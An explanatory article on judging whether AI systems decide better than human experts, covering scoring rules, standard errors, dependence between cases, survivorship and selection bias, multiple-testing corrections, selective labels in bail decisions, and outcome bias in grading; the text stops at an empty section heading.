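# Comparing AI judgement with human experts' track records when the cases are not independent

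## What a track record can show, and what independence means

A track record is the list of past decisions or forecasts made by a person, a team or an AI system, together with what happened after each one. Patients use track records to choose surgeons, and boards use them to choose chief executives. Companies and public offices now ask whether an AI system decides better than the people who do the work today, and they usually answer by comparing success rates. How informative that comparison is depends largely on whether the cases are independent. Two cases are independent if someone who already knows how good the decider is in general would learn nothing about the result of one from the result of the other.

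A decision here is a choice someone makes among options, using the information available at the time. Its outcome is what happens afterwards. A good decision can have a bad outcome, or the reverse. In the Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain*, for example, a person may sensibly apply for a job and not get it, or drive uninsured for a year and have no accident. Outcomes are also incomplete evidence. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) points out that managers usually see only the results of the option they chose, so even a good result doesn't show whether another option would have done better.

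Skill is the part of a decision-maker's results that would persist over new cases of the same kind, and luck is the rest. Mauboussin's *Untangling Skill and Luck* (2010) defines skill as the effective use of knowledge and luck as events that work for or against a person. This is nearly the same distinction, because he assumes that luck averages zero and so does not last. The mix of skill and luck varies by activity. RealClearMarkets' *Trying and Failing to Untangle Skill and Luck* (2011) places running races close to the skill extreme, since the fastest runner wins, and roulette at the luck extreme.

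If skill is what persists, an AI system that always misreads the same kind of invoice lacks skill with those invoices rather than having bad luck, because it will misread them again tomorrow. A fund manager whose forty shares all rose in one boom may only have been lucky, even with forty successes on record. Luck cancels out over many cases only if it is independent from case to case, and a single boom largely determined the luck of all forty shares.

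### Scoring a forecast

Some deciders state a probability, and a single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 80% right or wrong. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a way to score such forecasts for the US Weather Bureau, and it is still the most common measure. Its modern form, set out in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

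Brier added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. The ten forecasts in his worked example scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Most of the advantage over that flat forecast came from distinguishing occasions when rain was more likely from those when it was less likely.

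Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging. If a forecaster believes that the chance is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Lower scores are better, and the forecaster can change only the second term, which is zero only when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Some plausible scores lack it. *Scores FAQ*, from the large forecasting platform Metaculus, considers a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, a forecaster predicting whether a fair die will land on six would score higher on average by saying 5% (0.80) than by saying the true 17% (0.72).

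The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0. The 80% forecast of rain scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it does not. The choice between the two scores matters most for forecasters who are often nearly certain. A wrong forecast made at 99% has a logarithmic score of −4.6 and one made at 99.9% has a score of −6.9, while their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998. An AI system that is occasionally wrong at 99.9% can therefore have a tolerable Brier score but a poor logarithmic score.

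According to Metaculus, FutureEval is a running contest that compares AI systems with people by the difference in their logarithmic scores on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points a question ahead of the ten best bots, a lead too small to distinguish from chance.

A single score is almost useless under either rule. Someone who says 99% when the real chance is 80% will score better than someone who honestly says 80% four times in five, and will fall behind only over a run of questions. How many questions this takes depends on the standard error.

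### The standard error, with a worked comparison

Many decisions carry no probability at all, and somebody simply marks them right or wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test of an AI model as a sample from a much larger pool of questions that the test could have used, and takes the model's skill to be its average over the whole pool. The observed success rate will miss the pool's rate by some amount, and the standard error is the typical size of that miss. For n independent cases and an observed rate p, it is

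√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of 68%, the standard error is 4.7 points with 100 cases and 1.04 points with 2,000. Halving the error requires four times as many cases.

A hypothetical organisation has tried an AI system on 2,000 decisions. It also has the results of 1,000 other decisions of the same kind, 40 from each member of a panel of 25 experts.

| | Decisions | Right | Success rate | Standard error |
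|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 2,000 | 1,360 | 68% | 1.04 points |
| Panel of 25 experts | 1,000 | 640 | 64% | 1.52 points |
| Gap | | | 4 points | 1.84 points |

The standard error of the gap, calculated from the other two standard errors, is √(1.04² + 1.52²) = 1.84 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 4/1.84 = 2.17. By convention, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant, because two equally skilled deciders would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time. They would show a gap as large as this one about 3% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points, and a board that saw only these numbers could fairly conclude that the AI decides somewhat better.

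The conclusion depends on the 2,000 and the 1,000 under the square roots. If the standard error were 11% larger, at 2.04 points, z would fall to 1.96, and the gap does lose its significance once one allows for dependence between cases. Underestimates of that size are common in tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, observes that testers have mostly reported such results without error bars. The error bars they do report tend to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Miller recomputed the standard error for a reading test that asks several questions about each passage and got three times the value given by the simple formula.

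### Four ways in which records fail to be independent

Cases can share a cause in the world. Suppose a hurricane has a one-in-five chance of reaching a stretch of coast, where it would bring hours of rain. A forecaster who predicts rain for each of ten hours will be right for nearly all of them or wrong for nearly all of them, depending on whether the hurricane arrives. Over many storms, the success rate is still correct on average, but the formula overstates its precision because it counts ten cases where there was little more than one.

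A recent contest between AI models and investors shows how large the effect can be. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared their predictions of which of two projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money, for all 435 possible pairs of 30 projects. The best model ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, and the best of three investors 67%. If the pairs were independent, the 12-point gap would have a standard error of about 3 points and a z of about 4, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But each project appears in 29 of the pairs. One raised $481,926 when the average was about $44,000, and anyone who underrated it got many pairs wrong. Csaszar and his co-authors therefore resampled projects instead of pairs. They tested a related measure, how closely each predicted ranking matched the real one, and found that the model's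 lead over the same investor had a p-value of 0.063, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The model may well be better, but the evidence is weaker than 435 independent pairs would provide.

A different problem arises when one decider repeats the same error. One wrong entry in an examiner's answer key produces thirty wrong marks in a pile of thirty scripts. Repeated errors like this make it harder to predict how the decider will do on the next batch. The AI in the example was wrong 640 times. Suppose that 400 of those errors came from a single type of case, which made up a fifth of the total and which the AI always gets wrong, and that it was right in 85% of the rest. As long as new cases arrive in the same mixture, 68% remains a fair forecast. If the troublesome type grows to two fifths of the cases, the success rate drops to 51%, and the original standard error does not account for that change.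 Rewording the same question and counting each answer as a new case does not help either. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases.

A decider who has seen the other's answers can copy them, so the record no longer shows what that decider can add. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions, because people could get decent scores by copying it. AI systems can have the same opportunity. ForecastBench, the benchmark behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, gives entrants the market price on questions that come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. (Superforecasters are people chosen for top accuracy in earlier tournaments.) Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted 442 forecasters who scored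 worse than the price they had been given. In the worked example, if the experts saw the AI's answer before they decided, some of their 64% is due to the AI, and the 4-point gap doesn't measure how the two would compare if they worked separately.

The last kind of dependence comes from how people choose which cases or deciders to present. Someone who bets on horses may mention only the wins, for example. If people pick a record because of its result, it can no longer be used to tell whether the result came from skill. In September 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that a developer of an AI forecasting system had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. That return is equivalent to a little under sixteen doublings. If a million people each staked $35 on sixteen fair double-or-nothing bets in a row, about fifteen of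 them would win every time. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of American users, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The developer may be very skilled, but the return alone is weak evidence of it when it was picked out from so many users' results.

Selection also happens on a smaller scale, where a buyer of AI systems is more likely to encounter it. If a vendor tests ten systems, each with a true success rate of 66%, on 2,000 independent cases each, the highest score will be 67.6% on average. A vendor who reports only that score has produced nearly half of the 4-point gap through selection.

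### The order of the steps

Anyone making or checking such a comparison should first collect the whole record, including failures, because no later correction can make up for cases that nobody wrote down. A grader should then judge each decision by what the decider could have known at the time, preferably without knowing who the decider was. Once grading has settled the list of cases, the evaluator can count the independent ones, and their number determines how much of a good or bad score to attribute to luck. The evaluator should then check whether the AI made many different errors or repeated a few, and whether either side saw the other's answers. Old records often fail one of these checks in a way that can't be fixed. The comparison then needs a new test, in which the AI and the experts decide the same cases separately, before anyone knows the results.

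## Collecting the whole record, including failures and unseen outcomes

Whether a record is complete depends on the rule for what belongs in it, so the evaluator should write that rule before seeing any results. The rule should name the deciders, the kind of decision and the dates. It should cover people who have since left, AI systems that their makers have since withdrawn, and decisions to do nothing. For example, a board's decision to turn down a merger belongs in the record, even if the only trace of it is a line in the minutes. Minutes, loan files and server logs are better sources than memory, because deciders who list their own decisions may leave out the ones they would rather forget.

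For an AI system, the log should cover every version, change of instructions and retry. The Hindustan Times explains that developers of forecasting bots can give a bot a snapshot of the information available on some past date, see what it predicts, change its instructions and run it again on the same questions as often as they like. This is a sensible way to improve a bot, but the final score on those questions is the best of many attempts and does not belong in a track record.

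The evaluator should look up the outcomes only after the list is fixed, and some will be missing. Suppose the minutes show that the panel of 25 experts in the worked example made 1,100 decisions, and that the 1,000 on file are those whose results somebody wrote down. If the missing 100 were all wrong, the panel's success rate was 640/1,100, or 58.2%. If they were all right, it was 67.3%. The AI's success rate was 68%, so its lead could be anything from 0.7 to 9.8 percentage points before allowing for chance, which is a wide enough range to justify looking for the missing results.

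### How many perfect records luck produces

Suppose 1,000 people with no skill each make ten calls at even odds, such as whether a share will rise or fall in each of ten months. Each person's chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they guess independently, the chance of at least one perfect record is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. On average, about eleven people will get nine or more right. With 5,000 people, the chance of at least one perfect record rises to about 99%.

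Someone who meets only the winner cannot do this calculation, because it requires knowing how many people started and whether they guessed separately. If all 1,000 copied their calls from one newsletter, the chance that anyone would have a perfect record would be 1 in 1,024. If that happened, all 1,000 would have perfect records, which together would be no more convincing than one.

### Funds that vanished

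Mutual fund returns show how leaving out failures can raise an average. Swedroe's *How Survivorship Biases Happen* reports a calculation by the research firm Lipper. The 568 stock funds that existed in 1986 returned an average of 13.4% that year. By 1996, 24% of them had disappeared, and the average 1986 return of the remaining funds was 14.7%. If each fund counts equally, the ones that disappeared had returned an average of about 9.3% in 1986.

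This is survivorship bias, which can be avoided by listing every case at the start, before any drop out. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) took every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and followed it forward. When one fund merged into another, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors had received. Their estimates of the bias varied with the period and the measure of performance. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, reports these estimates as between zero and 2 percentage points a year, and cites 0.8 and 1.4 points from two other studies.

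Survivorship bias is worse in longer records, which usually inspire more confidence than short ones. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in the 2002 version of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found a bias of 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and 1 percentage point a year in samples longer than 15 years. When a record includes only survivors, a longer period gives more failures time to drop out.

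Missing failures can also make luck look like lasting skill. Brown et al. (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that this effect could be strong enough to explain the then-recent evidence that a fund's past returns predicted its future ones. The effect arises when funds differ in risk. Imagine 200 funds whose managers have no skill. Each year, 100 cautious funds gain or lose 2% on a coin toss, and 100 bold funds gain or lose 20%. Any fund that loses 20% closes, and the database deletes it. After two years, the database holds all the cautious funds and the 25 bold ones that won twice. Among these survivors, the funds that gained in the first year averaged a 6.7% return in the second, while those that lost in the first year averaged zero. In the full record, the first-year winners also averaged zero in the second year.

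In actual data the distortion can go in the opposite direction. Carhart and colleagues found that samples of survivors made performance look less persistent than it was. US funds tend to close after several poor years rather than one, so a fund with a bad first year stays in the database mainly if it then recovers. Because the direction depends on how the failures dropped out, no standard correction will work, and the evaluator needs the missing records. *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (2018) likewise argues that the short records of investment strategies that closed have to be counted along with the full records of those that lasted.

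Suppose the expert panel has also lost members. It once had 30, and five left after getting 88 of 200 decisions right between them. Including those five lowers the experts' success rate from 64% to 60.7% and widens the AI's lead from 4 points to 7.3. An organisation that wants to know how experts hired in this way perform should include them. If it only wants to know how the present panel will do, it can leave them out, but 64% is still a somewhat high estimate, because some of the remaining members kept their places through good luck.

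### How many top funds beat luck

Once all the funds are on the list, we can estimate how good the best of them would look if nobody had any skill. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, did this for 3,156 US funds between January 1984 and September 2006. They first estimated each fund's alpha, the return it earned beyond that of a comparable mix of passive investments. They then subtracted that alpha from the fund's monthly returns, which set its true alpha to zero but kept its ups and downs. Next they drew 273 months at random, with replacement, from the 273 in the period, so that some months were repeated and others missing, and estimated every fund's alpha again. They repeated this draw and estimation 10,000 times.

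In each simulation run, Fama and French used the same randomly drawn months for every fund. This preserved the tendency of funds that hold similar shares to rise and fall together. If they had drawn months separately for each fund, they would have treated 3,156 related records as independent and misjudged how extreme the luckiest results could be.

The table shows the alphas divided by their standard errors, so that funds with short and long histories can be compared.

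| Rank among funds | Luck alone (average of simulations) | Actual funds, after costs | Actual funds, before most costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After costs, funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample. In about 92% of the simulations, the funds at the same rank did even better, although most investors would see the actual funds' returns as evidence of skill. Actual funds matched the simulated ones only at about the 98th percentile. When Fama and French also allowed for momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep rising), actual funds did not match the simulated ones at any rank. About 30% of the funds had a positive alpha after costs, and Fama and French conclude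 that most of these were just lucky.

The comparison after costs is a fairly demanding test, because a true alpha of zero means a manager has enough skill to earn back the fund's fees. Before fees, there are signs of skill. The 95th percentile of actual funds was higher than that of 92% of the simulations, and Fama and French estimate that true alphas have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. Some managers pick shares well, but their investors rarely benefit. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* concludes that cheap index funds should do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

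Researchers still dispute how many funds are skilled. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that Fama and French's method can miss funds with large true alphas, because some funds get too few months in a simulation. A rival method often finds skill where there is none. The evidence that most apparent winners were lucky is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact count of skilled funds.

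### Why the very best may not be the most able

If luck affects everyone about equally, the top performer is still the best bet, even after some good luck. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) examines what happens when luck affects some people more than others.

Suppose 200 managers are split evenly between a steady market and a volatile one, and half the managers in each are able. In the steady market, the able managers earn 10% and the others lose 10%. In the volatile market, a coin toss decides whether a manager gains 100% or loses 50%, regardless of ability. The 50 best results all come from the volatile market, and only half of those managers are able. The next 50 results are the 10% gains, all earned by able managers. A board that hires from the top 50 therefore does no better than one that hires at random.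 Denrell and Liu cite chance and self-reinforcing success as reasons why results can be so loosely related to ability. For example, an early lucky success may bring in customers, who then bring in more customers.

*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes a study by Denrell and Christina Fang of the quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts that The Wall Street Journal collected from economists. The forecasters who stayed close to the consensus were the most accurate overall. Those who had made one or two bold calls that came true gained a reputation for wisdom, although they were wrong more often than right. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) derives the result from a formal model and also finds it in two laboratory experiments. People who often make extreme forecasts are the most likely to predict an extreme event, but making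 such forecasts often is usually a sign of poor judgement.

Repeated selection does not necessarily solve the problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that when an organisation keeps removing its weakest performers, the average skill of those who remain can rise at first and later fall. This can happen when luck is occasionally enormous and carries over from one period to the next, so that only the extremely lucky survive every round.

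### Unpublished versions and celebrated trades

In a practice called incubation, fund companies start several small funds with their own money and open only those that do well to the public. The early returns of these funds then enter the databases. Fama and French excluded each fund until it reached $5 million in assets to limit this effect, and concluded that the effect probably mattered little to their results.

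AI companies have been able to do something similar on a larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many private versions there and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images.

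To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, each give or take about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error of a score is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also found larger gains in simulations, but their figures are hard to reconcile. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

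Part of such a gain can be real. When versions differ, the one with the highest score is probably both better and luckier than the others, so a company has good reason to release it. The published score is still too high by the amount of luck in it. Singh and colleagues add that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Most of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses. They mainly propose that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. A buyer can get much of the same protection by asking the vendor how many versions it tried and then testing the chosen one on new cases. Contest organisers can likewise pick a team of bots using questions that do not count towards the result.

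AI trading wins are harder to check, since outsiders don't know how many people tried. The developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi works on a forecasting system called Preseen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions him alongside the founder of another firm, who said its AI was beating the stock market by 25%, and remarks that this could be luck. The same article suggests taking the Kalshi result more seriously than sixteen lucky doublings, because an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. A steady gain over thousands of small, unrelated bets would be strong evidence of skill, but a gain from a few large bets on related events would not. The final balance doesn't show which happened, but a list of every bet would, if it covered any other accounts the developer had used.

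Preseen's wider record is good but mixed. Its bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, and first in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, where it beat every human. In the summer Cup it stood around 40th at one point and finished outside the top five. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat the Kalshi return, because his AI had already taken the easy profits there and rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest. So even if the return came entirely from skill, it is weak evidence of what the system would earn next.

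### Correcting for many tests

An evaluator who knows how many deciders there were can adjust for that number with a simple calculation. Suppose a company compares ten AI systems with its experts and calculates a p-value for each system, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the experts were equally skilled. If the ten tests are independent and there are no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05.

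The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests and accept only p-values below the result, here 0.005. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it misses many true ones. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict procedure that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. To keep that rate at 5%, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests.

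| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 |

The last three systems have p-values above 0.3. The evaluator then finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit. Here that is the fourth row, so the first four systems count as different from the experts, including the second, whose p-value exceeded its own limit. Six systems would have counted as different without a correction, and only one with the Bonferroni correction. The fifth p-value, 0.030, belongs to the AI in the worked example (z = 2.17). Its 4-point lead is significant if it was the only system tested, but not if it was one of these ten.

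The coin-callers show why the limit rises with rank. A perfect record of ten calls has a p-value of about 0.00098 (1/1,024). The first limit among 1,000 tests is 0.00005, so a lone perfect record falls far short, and that person would need fifteen correct calls in a row to pass. But if twenty people had perfect records, the limit for the twentieth would be 0.001, and all twenty would pass. We would expect luck to produce only about one of those twenty records, or 5%.

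The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many cases in which the results tend to rise and fall together, but in those cases the mistakes come in bunches. If the company compares all ten systems with the same 1,000 expert decisions and the experts did unusually badly on those cases, several systems will all look better than they are. A stricter version of the procedure, which is safe under any kind of dependence, divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/10, which comes to 2.93. Only the first system would pass it. Both versions require an accurate count of the systems tested. If a vendor tests 27 systems and reports ten, the limits will be too generous, as they will be if someone picks a few winners out of the hundreds of forecasters on ForecastBench.

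### Outcomes seen only for the choice made

Even a full list has gaps when the decision determines what anyone can observe. A court finds out whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases that person. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders and employers have it too, since they never see how a rejected borrower or applicant would have done.

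Missing outcomes tend to make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose judges can see which teenagers belong to gangs, which the data do not record, and release only those who don't. Released teenagers will then rarely reoffend, and an algorithm trained on the data may recommend releasing the jailed ones too. Its mistake can't be detected because there are no outcomes for the jailed group. This problem doesn't arise when an algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, because that person's outcome is on record.

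*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses this and the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom reoffend, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, 14 of whom reoffend. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and jails the 10 it ranks highest. If 6 of those 10 had reoffended, the remaining 80 include 12 who did. The algorithm has then released as many people as the strict judge, but 12 of them reoffend instead of 14, and the outcome is known for all 80 because the lenient judge released them.

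This method requires that the two judges receive similar defendants, which holds if the court assigns cases more or less at random. The lenient judge chose the first 10 defendants to jail, so crediting the whole gain to the algorithm also requires assuming that lenient judges are not unusually good at spotting the most dangerous defendants. The method cannot be used to evaluate releasing people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

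In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to about 42% with no more crime. In their 2017 working paper, they reported similar results from national data, along with evidence that judges react to irrelevant details as if they were informative. They also warn that the comparison depends on the goal of the decision, since a judge who seems to predict badly may care about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts.

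Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomized experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided 1,891 first-arrest cases, choosing between release on a signature and cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and nine facts about criminal history. The researchers treated two kinds of decision as errors: releasing someone who then misbehaved, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved if released on a signature. They could not count the second kind directly.

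Researchers could measure the change in unnecessary bail without knowing how many people would behave if released. Because chance decided which cases came with the formula's recommendation, the share of people who would behave is the same in both halves, apart from sampling error. Suppose that share is 70 in every 100. If the judge releases 60 of those 70 without the formula and 62 with it, unnecessary bail falls by 2, from 10 to 8. If the share were 75, it would fall from 15 to 13, which is the same change.

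The recommendations raised the judge's agreement with the formula from 70% of cases to 76%, but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge released people on a signature in 705 of 943 cases without the formula and 705 of 948 cases with it.

The experiment had no group in which the formula decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits on how well it would have done. They knew the outcome where the formula recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, but had to consider every possible outcome where the formula recommended release and the judge demanded cash. The limits were narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have imposed clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge. Its total error rate for new violent crime was also significantly higher. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but it was tested in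 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The data are interim, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate the method.

The design assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would be false if the judge told defendants about the recommendation and they changed their behaviour. The design also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case does not change how the judge decides the next, but it could, since the same judge works with and without the formula. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible. But they do not have to assume that their data contain everything the judge knew, as Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) stress in the published version.

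The two studies compared different things, although they seem to disagree about whether algorithms beat judges. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail constant, so their result reflects how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin formula was harsher than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see its recommendations, the formula recommended cash bail for 36% of people, and the judge imposed it on 25%. Only about 5% of those arrested went on to commit a new violent offence, so a harsher rule mostly adds bail for people who would not have committed one. The formula may rank defendants poorly, or it may rank them well but use the wrong threshold for recommending bail. An organisation comparing an AI with its loan officers faces the same ambiguity if the AI and the officers approve different numbers of loans.

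### Rejected options in business

Neither method is much use for a chief executive's major decisions. A court spreads thousands of similar cases among several judges, but a company considers a particular merger only once, and the decision is not randomly assigned among chief executives who differ in how willing they are to merge. If the company turns the merger down, there is usually no outcome to score.

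Evaluators can sometimes see how a rejected option turned out. A rival may buy the target, or a start-up that one investor refused may flourish with another's money. This is useful evidence, but it shows how the option did under someone else, who may have paid a different price or managed the business better. An evaluator who looks only at the rejected options that became famous is also, once again, selecting a record by its result. Companies can randomise smaller and more frequent choices, such as prices or the wording of an offer, so that an AI and a manager can both build up a record with something to compare it to. For large choices, a company can usually do no more than write down each serious option, and what the decider expected of it, before anyone knows how the chosen one will turn out.

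## Grading the decision and not its outcome or the decider's reputation

Once the list of decisions is complete, graders mark each one, usually knowing how it turned out and who made it. Both facts tend to change the mark. Outcome bias is grading a decision by its result instead of by what the decider could have known at the time. Graders may also let one known success or a general impression of the decider raise every other mark, which is called the halo effect. Either bias can make luck look like skill before anyone calculates a success rate.

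### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students fifteen medical cases. In one, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with a reminder to judge the thinking behind it. They gave it 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions.

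Across all matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the mark by an average of 0.70 points. The students marked the success higher in 44% of pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Every student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

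The students might have suspected that a physician knew something about the patient that the case left out. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Forty students rated the choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. The result of the rejected option also affected the ratings. Students rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A board that turned down a merger can therefore expect a lower rating if the target later does well under another owner.

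Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of about 2,000 people, used nearly the same case and found scores of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure. The gap was similar in a later wave.

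The larger effect in the replication may partly reflect a difference of opinion about whether outcomes should count. Most of Aiyer's participants thought they should, and only 44 said they should not. Even those 44 rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96. Neither the original experiment nor the replication had a group that saw no outcome, so we can't tell whether people raise their ratings after a success or lower them after a failure.

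Professionals make similar mistakes with their own decisions. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it carried almost no information.

### How far one outcome should move a grade

The main argument for using outcomes is that graders often cannot see everything the decider knew. A project's failure may be a sign that the manager ignored a warning that was never recorded. Baron and Hershey accept this argument, and say that a grader who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably suspect bad decisions. They add that outcomes are especially useful when deciders have a motive to mislead the grader about what they knew.

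Bayes' rule shows how much one outcome is worth. The odds that a decision was sound, after the grader learns the outcome, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

(chance of that outcome if the decision was sound) / (chance of that outcome if it was unsound)

Suppose that 70% of sound decisions of some kind succeed and 50% of unsound ones do. A grader who starts at even odds that a decision was sound should multiply those odds by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 after a success and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after a failure. The first row of the table gives the resulting probabilities.

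| Share of sound and unsound decisions that succeed | Chance that the decision was sound, before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| 70% and 50%, with a convincing file | 90% | 93% | 84% |
| 99% and 90% | 50% | 52% | 9% |

When the file is good, the outcome adds less information, as the second row shows. The third row is closer to the shuttle case, where success is routine, so another success is weak evidence and a failure is strong evidence. If the grader knows everything the decider knew, the two chances in the fraction are equal and the outcome should not change the mark. The students grading the roulette gambles knew everything the decider knew, yet their marks moved by 14 points.

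Evidence from outcomes also accumulates. Suppose a decider's choices are either all sound or all unsound, with even odds of each. Ten successes in a row would raise the probability that they are sound to 97% if the cases were independent, but only to 58% if one cause settled all ten. The success rate may therefore be a reasonable grade for the AI's 2,000 decisions in the worked example, depending on how many of the cases were independent. It is a poor grade for a chief executive's six mergers, so someone has to read the reasons for those decisions.

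*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on measuring the decisions of language models, treats outcomes as a defensible measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that deciders have suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. An AI that isn't given crucial documents may decide well with the information it has and still fail often. Its low success rate is still a good reason not to rely on it until it gets those documents.

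### The halo effect

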